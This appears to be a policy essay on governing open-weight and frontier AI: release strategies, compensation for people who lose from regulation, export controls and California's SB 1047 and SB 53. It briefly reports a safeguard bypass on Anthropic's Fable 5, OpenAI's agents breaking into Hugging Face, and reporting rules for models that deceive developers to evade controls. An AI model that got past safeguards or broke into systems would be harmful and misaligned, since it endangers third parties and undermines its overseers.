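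Comparing a new model with open models makes sense, because withholding it does little good once an equally dangerous one is public. Comparing it with closed models is harder to defend. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would move to a less strict level as soon as closed models improved, even if safeguards stopped criminals from getting the same help from any of them. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten releases each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by two points. A fixed limit on particular capabilities would prevent both problems.

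### The case against a few gatekeepers

Some defenders of open models would allow a release even if it added some risk, because they think restricting access would be worse. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose non-proliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that because the knowledge is widespread and training gets cheaper every year, governments could keep AI scarce only through increasingly intrusive control. The few companies allowed to build it would become single points of failure, since a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it. If the restrictions then failed, society would have few other defences.

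Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in resilience by strengthening the things that attackers target. Email filters, for instance, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, takes a similar view in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants society to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He prefers those that don't need a central authority to decide who is trustworthy, because he fears that whoever controls the most powerful AI could dominate everyone else.

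Governments as well as companies could abuse control over access to AI. A government that licenses access can deny it to a critical newspaper or an opposition party. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* accordingly treats the effect of restrictions on liberty and innovation as a greater danger than open models. It is unclear whether US law protects model weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

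Restricting open models could concentrate power, and that may be as hard to reverse as a model's release. A few companies that control a technology everyone needs can use their profits to defend the rules that protect them, and officials with emergency powers may be slow to give them up. A legislator who counts only the irreversible harm from open models therefore overlooks the lasting harm that restrictions could cause.

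### The open letter of July 2026

These arguments entered national politics on 24 July 2026, when a large group of companies signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which calls on American policymakers to support open models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. They argue that open models lower prices, give customers control over their data and let many researchers find flaws. They ask policymakers to invest public money in computing power and datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions". In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban.

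Many signatories would profit from the success of open-weight AI. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent servers, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but the title of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) indicates that it also opposes a blanket ban. The main disagreement is therefore about the most dangerous models.

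A company can support open weights in general and still oppose a particular release, as OpenAI's position shows. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI also has a commercial interest here, because GLM-5.3 competes with its products.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights, but they name no capability that should be withheld. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but published weights cannot be recalled, and their harms may be demonstrated only after release.

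### Why plurality does not settle it

Having many developers protects against the failure or abuse of any one of them, but it also makes a fatal mistake more likely, because it takes only one developer to publish a dangerous model that everyone can then copy. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of publishing a model that lets an amateur start an epidemic. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five independent developers and about 63% with 100.

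Resilience helps only where defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Making and distributing a vaccine takes even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works best against frequent, limited harms, from which society can learn and recover.

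Open weights also don't disperse computing power. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 30 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A user can rent a server, but a few large companies own most of the suitable ones. A group with 1,000 times as many chips as another can run roughly 1,000 times as many copies of the same model. Smaller models reduce the problem. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before. Openness mainly protects people from losing access and from paying a monopoly's prices, and does much less to give them equal power.

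In a 2025 essay, Buterin suggested a last-resort way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. This would limit every developer without requiring anyone to decide who may publish a model, though someone would still have to control the mechanism.

### An exemption with a limit

The EU AI Act is meant to favour openness without exempting the most dangerous models. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for this exemption, the developer must let anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose developers charge for them or forbid commercial use.

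The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An open model above that threshold has the same safety duties as a closed one. This division is sensible in principle, because documentation prevents few disasters and dropping the requirement helps researchers and hobbyists.

The EU's training-compute threshold misses some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is little more than half the threshold and less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index, close to GPT-5's 150. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but by then the weights may be public. It can also ask the developer to withdraw or recall the model, but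 for an open model this only stops official downloads.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can publish a weaker version first and wait to see how people use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Releasing a weaker version first won't reveal a dangerous skill that only the stronger version has. Developers also can't see what people do with downloaded copies. They would learn more by hosting the full model first, studying how people use it, and publishing the weights later. Even then, criminals could wait for the weights before doing anything suspicious.

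### Access for vetted users

Toh and Jain propose that a public body sort models into three tiers. Models for learning could have open weights. More capable models for research and development would require registration and, at the upper end, monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and they could not download the weights. Anthropic already limits its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that do defensive security work.

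Vetting users lets the developer keep the power to withdraw the model and gives some defenders a head start. It works less well for defenders who have not been approved when an attack comes. A large bank can easily prove its legitimacy, but an unpaid programmer who maintains widely used software may struggle to. Access also depends on governments, as users abroad found in June 2026, when US export controls temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5.

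Giving vetted researchers the weights themselves would preserve more of the benefits of openness, but a single careless recipient could leak them. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later.

### Open release after a delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners used the model. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Defenders could fix some of these before attackers had the same tool.

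How long to delay releasing a model's weights depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws it can find. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws, each flaw still open when the weights are released causes $1 million of harm, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every month. Suppose also that users lose $100 million in savings for each month of delay.

| Delay | Flaws still open | Harm | Lost savings | Total cost |
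|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Two weeks | 707 | $707 million | $50 million | $757 million |
| Three months | 125 | $125 million | $300 million | $425 million |
| Six months | 16 | $16 million | $600 million | $616 million |

Three months is close to the best delay here. If defenders fixed only 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month delay would cost $1,029 million, which is worse than immediate release. Waiting is therefore valuable only if defenders fix flaws quickly enough during the delay. Epoch's Firefox result suggests that the delay should last until users have installed the fixes, not just until programmers have written them.

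Developers will tend to choose too short a delay before releasing a model openly, because other people suffer the attacks. A law could set a minimum delay for models that exceed a dangerous threshold in hacking tests. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models doesn't cover open ones, so American developers currently set the delay themselves. A rule in one country would lose much of its effect if foreign developers published equally capable models during the delay.

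### Leaving the dangerous skill out

A developer can also publish the weights of a model that lacks the dangerous capability. In November Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. This approach would keep nearly all the benefits of openness if nobody could easily restore the missing capability.

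The best evidence comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of small open models. The models still lacked knowledge of these threats after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the filtering didn't reduce their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a frontier model, which might infer the missing facts.

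Hacking ability is harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Z.ai reports that the hacking ability of *GLM-5.3* grew faster than expected as the company scaled up later training. Removing that ability thoroughly would probably make the model worse at programming, which is one of its main uses.

A legislature could therefore treat hacking and biological weapons differently. For hacking, it could require developers to wait before publishing a model, which would give defenders time to fix their software. A few months may not be enough to develop a vaccine, so for biological weapons it could require developers to filter the training data and show that the model stays safe after others retrain it. Developers would have to keep a model closed if it failed that test, but could still publish models that passed.

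## Can those who lose from an efficient rule be compensated?

When a developer has to keep a dangerous model closed, it loses customers, and the hospitals and researchers who would have run the model themselves lose too. Economists' standard answer is that the government should choose the efficient rule and make up for any unfairness by other means, usually taxes and public spending.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the underlying principle in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). A government with several independent goals generally needs at least as many independent instruments. Suppose each unit of strictness *r* in a safety rule lowers a risk by 2 points and costs low-income households $3 million. The government wants to lower the risk by 10 points and leave those households no worse off. With a payment to them of *t* million dollars, the two goals are

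2r = 10

t − 3r = 0

The rule alone can't be efficient and also leave the households no worse off, because a strictness of 5 costs them $15 million. Adding a $15 million payment to the households achieves both goals. If the government also wants more independent developers, it needs a third instrument, because neither the rule nor the payment creates any.

### Why economists prefer taxes to fairer rules

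Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that the second instrument required by Tinbergen's principle should be the income tax. Taxing high earners to help the poor weakens their incentive to earn more. A legal rule that takes the same amount from the same people weakens that incentive equally, and also distorts the activity it governs.

Kaplow and Shavell's main example is liability for accidents. Under the efficient rule, people pay for the harm they cause, and accidents cost each person $1,000 on average, including precautions. A court could instead charge rich people more than the harm they cause and poor people less, but then rich people would be too careful and poor people not careful enough. Kaplow and Shavell assume that this rule saves someone with no income $500 and costs someone who earns $100,000 an extra $1,000, with the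 effect changing linearly with income in between. They then design a new income tax to do the redistribution instead of the liability rule.

| | Income of $0 | Income of $100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident costs, redistributive rule | $500 | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| Original tax (minus means a payment received) | −$2,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **−$1,500** | **$20,000** | **$9,250** |
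| Accident costs, efficient rule | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| New tax | −$2,500 | $19,000 | $8,250 |
| **Total** | **−$1,500** | **$20,000** | **$9,250** |

The totals are the same at every income, so people are as well off as before and have the same reason to work. But the government collects $250 more per person, the amount the redistributive rule wasted. If the government returns this money, everyone gains.

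The same reasoning applies to the two hypothetical safety rules compared earlier. Rule A would cost people on half the median income $100 million, and rule B would cost people on twice the median income $150 million. The government could adopt rule A, tax the richer group $100 million, and give the money to the poorer group. The poorer group would then lose nothing, and the richer group would pay $50 million less than under rule B.

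Kaplow and Shavell add that legal rules are a clumsy way to redistribute money to the poor. Lawsuits move money only between the parties, and a company that expects to pay its customers more in damages will usually raise its prices to match.

### Where the argument fails

The argument holds only if someone actually pays the compensation, which the Kaldor-Hicks test does not require. An agency that writes AI rules cannot change the income tax, so the payment would depend on a separate vote in the legislature.

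How likely that vote has to be depends on how much weight a dollar gets when a poorer person pays it. At the weights used earlier (*e* = 1.4), rule A has a weighted cost of about $264 million without compensation and $38 million with it, compared with $57 million for rule B. If *p* is the probability that the compensation is paid, rule A is better only if

264 × (1 − p) + 38 × p < 57

which requires *p* to be above about 92%. At *e* = 0.5, anything above 50% is enough.

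Experience with trade policy suggests that 92% is optimistic. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help American workers who lost their jobs to imports. The program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022, while imports continued. Kaplow and Shavell largely set aside such political limits, but they point out that legislators who refuse to redistribute through taxes would probably notice if courts tried to do it instead.

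Compensation through taxes also misses people whose losses are unrelated to their income. Suppose a rule removes an AI diagnostic tool that 1,000 people with a rare disease relied on, and each loses $10,000. If they are spread among a million people with similar incomes, a tax cut that returns the $10 million to that income group gives each person $10. Kaplow and Shavell concede that a few people might lose in this way, but reply that legal rules would be no better at avoiding it. Their reply holds for a rule that merely favours the poor, but a narrow exemption that keeps the diagnostic tool available would help exactly the people who relied on it. A compensation fund could also help them if they could prove their losses, but it would miss people who never learn that a rule affected them, like the borrowers in the credit-scoring example.

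Money is also a poor substitute for openness and plurality. If a rule forces an independent laboratory to close, the government can pay its owners the full value of the company, but everyone else has one fewer developer to turn to. A researcher who can't inspect a model's weights could use a grant for other work, but would still be unable to inspect them. To repair these losses, a government has to supply something closer to what the rule took away, such as computing power or free safety tests.

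### Public computing

Besides imposing duties on developers, California's frontier law, SB 53, creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud-computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The cluster should support research that benefits the public and widen access to computing power, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members, including academics, technical experts, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Its report is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover the cluster's cost, possible funding sources and who may use it.

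None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said this was why nobody had yet appointed the consortium. By July a non-profit was asking for donations on the fundraising site Manifund so that it could write the report itself. State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official listing, still showed no report in August. Since then there has been no clear sign that the state has funded the cluster. Developers' duties under SB 53, meanwhile, began in January 2026.

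CalCompute would not compensate the companies that SB 53 burdens most, which are large and have plenty of chips. It would help universities and small companies that already couldn't afford computing power before the law. This could still offset some of the market concentration that safety rules might cause, with California's taxpayers or private donors paying for it.

National programmes are further along. The US National Science Foundation has been piloting a National AI Research Resource since January 2024, with help from more than 25 companies. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects, and in September 2026 the foundation announced an operations centre for the programme, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The programme still has no permanent legal status, so a future administration could easily end it. Britain is spending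 £76 million ($102 million) on equipment and five years of service for four research computing centres (ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*).

These sums are enough for academics to study and adapt models, but far too small to create a new frontier developer. If prices fall as assumed in the discussion of compute thresholds, a single training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $340 million in 2026, more than three times the whole British programme.

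Companies have promised much more. In October eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science (FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion of this and OpenAI $200 million. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that none of it is cash, and that the White House didn't say how the companies had valued the credits or when they would deliver them. Credits valued at list price can cost a company much less to provide. They also tie scientists to the companies that supply them, so even credits that help research a lot do little for plurality.

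### Publicly funded testing

A government could also pay for small developers' safety tests. This would keep the protection lost under an exemption and spare start-ups a cost that large companies hardly notice. Ten outside testers working for 60 days would cost $1.8 million, as calculated earlier, so testing 20 start-ups a year would cost $36 million. If the five largest developers shared this through a levy, each would pay about $7 million a year.

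Giving start-ups free safety tests can also lead them to build models that aren't worth the full cost. Suppose a start-up's model would be worth $1 million to society, before subtracting the $1.8 million cost of the test needed to make sure it is safe. If the start-up gets the test for free, it may build the model, and society loses $800,000. A legislature might accept some losses of this kind to keep more developers in the market, and could limit them by asking start-ups to pay a share of the cost.

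Existing programmes cover only part of the need. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities run regulatory sandboxes, in which they supervise a company while it develops and tests a system. Small companies can normally take part for free, at taxpayers' expense. Sandboxes mainly help companies that make products such as recruitment software. To help developers test for dangerous capabilities, AISI gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, but a small developer still has to find and pay people who can use it well.

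### Sharing the gains from AI

Larger proposals would share the gains from AI with people who own none of it. They would mostly compensate people for losses caused by AI itself, such as lost jobs, and only incidentally for losses caused by AI rules.

| Proposal | Loss it would repair | Who would pay | Has money moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall commitment | Extreme concentration of profits | Shareholders of companies that make the promise | No company has reached the profits that would trigger it |
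| Tax on compute or tokens | Lost wages, or whatever the government spends it on | AI companies and their customers | No such tax appears to be in force |
| Public wealth fund | Missing out on rising share prices | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Some existing state funds own AI shares |
| Anthropic's economic framework | Lost jobs and lower wages | Undecided | No payments appear to have followed |

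*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by researchers at Oxford, sets out the idea of a windfall commitment, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs little to make because the profits may never come, but a company may also abandon it when they look more likely. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. That stake may be worth more or less than the original promise, but OpenAI could change the terms without asking the public, who stood to benefit.

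A tax doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Compute taxes, discussed earlier as a way to reduce risk, could also raise money to share. A token tax would charge for each use of a model. In 2025 Amodei suggested taking perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. On $100 billion of annual revenue, this would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per American.

Kaplow and Shavell consider a tax on a particular product a worse way to redistribute than an income tax, but a better one than an inefficient legal rule. Their example is a tax on yachts, which discourages wealthy people from sailing as well as from working. A tax on AI tokens would similarly discourage useful AI, and low-income customers would bear some of its cost. Such a tax makes more sense if each use of AI also has an external cost.

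A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies and spend the returns on public services or pay them out as a dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. Norway's oil fund already owns shares in many listed technology companies, so Norwegians have a small stake in AI's success. But a stake has to be very large to matter to each person. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A fund that owned 5% of the company would hold shares worth about $48 billion, or $142 per American. If it paid out 4% of that each year, each person would get less than $6 a year.

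Anthropic's economic framework, published in June 2026 alongside its safety framework, focuses on workers. It proposes capital accounts (investments held in each person's name), wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, but leaves funding and other details for later debate (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that Amodei's accompanying essay also discusses redistribution, such as a universal basic income, and the tracking of job losses.

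Wage insurance is one example of how much the missing details matter. If AI pushes a worker from a $60,000 job into a $40,000 one, insurance that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year. Covering a million such workers would cost $10 billion a year, more than three times what the token tax above would raise. Anthropic said in June that it intended to give its job-displacement framework "substantial financial backing", which could mean money for workers or money to promote the policy. According to the Fudan analysis, the whole essay is partly a way to reassure investors before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Such a motive would be a reason to want the payments written into law, though it would not make the proposals bad.

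So far, AI's gains have reached the public mainly through ordinary taxes. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* says that tax revenue associated with the AI industry is supporting the state's finances. The budget counts on $18 billion more tax revenue over three years than the governor forecast in January, though some of the increase may not come from AI. Relying on ordinary taxes is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend, but it also means that every public service competes for the money. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) says that the budget commits a third of any further increase, after other legal requirements, to paying off $3.9 billion that the state owes schools and community colleges.

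### When the losers live abroad

All of these remedies require a government that can tax the winners and pay the losers. When a US rule harms people in other countries, no such government exists. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to Americans and costs foreigners $600 million. Americans could compensate the foreigners in full and still gain $400 million, but nobody can make them do it. If the rule cost foreigners $3 billion, it would make the world worse off overall, yet it could still pass a US analysis that counts only American gains and losses.

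The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have divided countries into three groups and limited their access to advanced AI chips.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, Kenya | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, unless buyers or governments met extra conditions |
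| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia | Effectively none |

The security argument was that China could get around existing controls by smuggling chips through other countries or renting data centres there. The administration also wanted the most powerful data centres to be in places where models would be hard to steal. The rule therefore required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models.

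The main new losers would have been buyers in the middle group. A flat cap per country is also very unequal per person. It would have allowed Switzerland one chip for every 180 people and India one for every 29,000.

Under the rule, a government that agreed to match US security and export policies could double its country's cap to 100,000 chips. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to about 320,000 over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap, which would have protected most universities. These terms reduced the loss for countries able to meet them, but a poor country without secure data centres or much to offer Washington would have gained little.

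On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The administration has since preferred deals with individual governments, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A country can benefit from such a deal if it has money to invest, but most poor countries lack that money.

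### The directive of 12 June 2026

The next major restriction applied to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026, in a private letter, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

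Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit its use for hacking. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. If the method worked broadly, anyone with a Fable account could have had one of the world's best hacking tools, so the government had a plausible case for acting quickly.

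Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

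Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor way to target it. An American criminal could use the same trick, and most foreign users are no threat. An order to suspend the affected capability for everyone until Anthropic had fixed the safeguards would have matched the risk more closely, and both foreigners and Americans could have kept using the model for other work.

The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the 18-day-old controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that access to Mythos 5 for more partners, including some overseas, was still only planned at that point.

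Anthropic apologised and kept its older models available, but neither the company nor the government appears to have offered customers compensation for the interruption. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Those promises addressed the government's concern but did not make up for the users' loss.

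Foreign users may have benefited because Anthropic cut off Americans too. If the company had been able to check every user's nationality, American customers would have kept their access and had less reason to complain. A future order could therefore last longer if developers learn to sort users by citizenship. The government was already limiting access to other models. At its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal process.

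Some of the benefit of a restricted model can reach people who aren't allowed to use it. When an approved organisation uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a widely used browser, the browser's maker can send the same fix to users in Nairobi and New York. A government that restricts a hacking model could require approved users to report the flaws they find to the software's maker within a set time, whatever country the maker is in. This would protect people abroad from some of the attacks that the restriction is meant to prevent, without anyone sending them money, though it would not replace the model's other uses.

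## How have legislatures settled these conflicts, and who had a say?

Legislatures seldom compensate the people who lose from an AI rule, and more often change the rule until enough opponents accept it. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a much milder one by the same senator a year later.

### What SB 1047 would have required

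Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It would also have required independent audits and imposed substantial fines, according to *California's Approach to AI Governance*, a summary from Georgetown University's CSET research centre.

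Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. The most serious objection was that developers would probably stop publishing model weights if they might be held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Fortune* that universities and start-ups would suffer most, because they build on models that larger companies publish.

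The claim that the bill would directly burden start-ups was weaker, since hardly any could spend $100 million on a training run. Eight Californian members of Congress also wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Wiener made several concessions in August 2024. He dropped a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Someone who adapted another company's model would take on the developer's duties only after spending $10 million on it. The attorney general could no longer seek fines before a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, though he could still ask a court to order compliance.

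The limit on fines moved the bill from preventing harm towards imposing liability for it. Liability is a weak incentive when the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. In return, Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta remained opposed.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are arguments for covering more models, but the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't consider the setting either. The veto seems to have had more to do with the bill's strict duties, and the opposition to them,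 than with its threshold.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise him: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check what they say. The report took no position on any bill, but it argued that good evidence includes simulations and past experience with other technologies as well as harm that has already happened, which weakens the objection that a risk is hypothetical.

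Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow this advice. According to his California State Senate press release, the bill legally required Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to keep promises they had already made. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The table compares the two California bills with New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026) summarise the last three of these four in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff.

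| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer must follow its own framework | Developer must assess and reduce the risk |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Developer says whether it used one | Developer says whether it used one | External evaluators for most new frontier models |
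| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most important safety provision to be dropped was the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no specific standards for what developers disclose, so a large developer that promises little in its safety framework has few commitments it can violate.

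SB 53 also has no shutdown duty, and it drops SB 1047's requirement that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power identify their customers. Legislators added compulsory audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. SB 53's fines are also lower than SB 1047's. At the prices assumed earlier, the compute for a run of 10²⁷ operations costs about $340 million, so SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $34 million for a first violation that caused harm.

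California gained a law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and other developers fought less hard than they had fought SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises the California law's reliance on disclosure because it leaves developers room to experiment with safety methods.

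Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how likely a strict law was to pass. If SB 53 prevents only 10% of the harm that SB 1047 would have prevented, passing it was still better than holding out for SB 1047 if SB 1047 had less than a 10% chance of becoming law over the same period. With Newsom in office until January 2027, the chance was probably that low. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a weak law makes legislators less willing to pass a strong one.

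### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report. Kodama and Chen explain that developers must report deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen weights, catastrophes that have already happened, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The break-in apparently fit none of these categories.

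Bargaining over the bill created this gap. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that lawmakers had weakened a duty to report hacking incidents so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in, because it counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if the action clearly raised the risk of critical harm.

The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin, 2026). OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

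*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementation, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still has to strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials have yet to settle how detailed safety frameworks must be and how to sort the incident reports they receive. SB 53 was meant mainly to produce evidence for later laws, so missing the year's best-known incident is a serious failure. Outsiders can't yet judge how much else developers have reported, because the state won't publish anonymised summaries until 2027.

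Verification is the weakest part of "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments also limited the law's special whistleblower protection to employees who assess or manage risk, which Winshell (2025) criticises in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is too strong, however, because the state's general labour law protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53.

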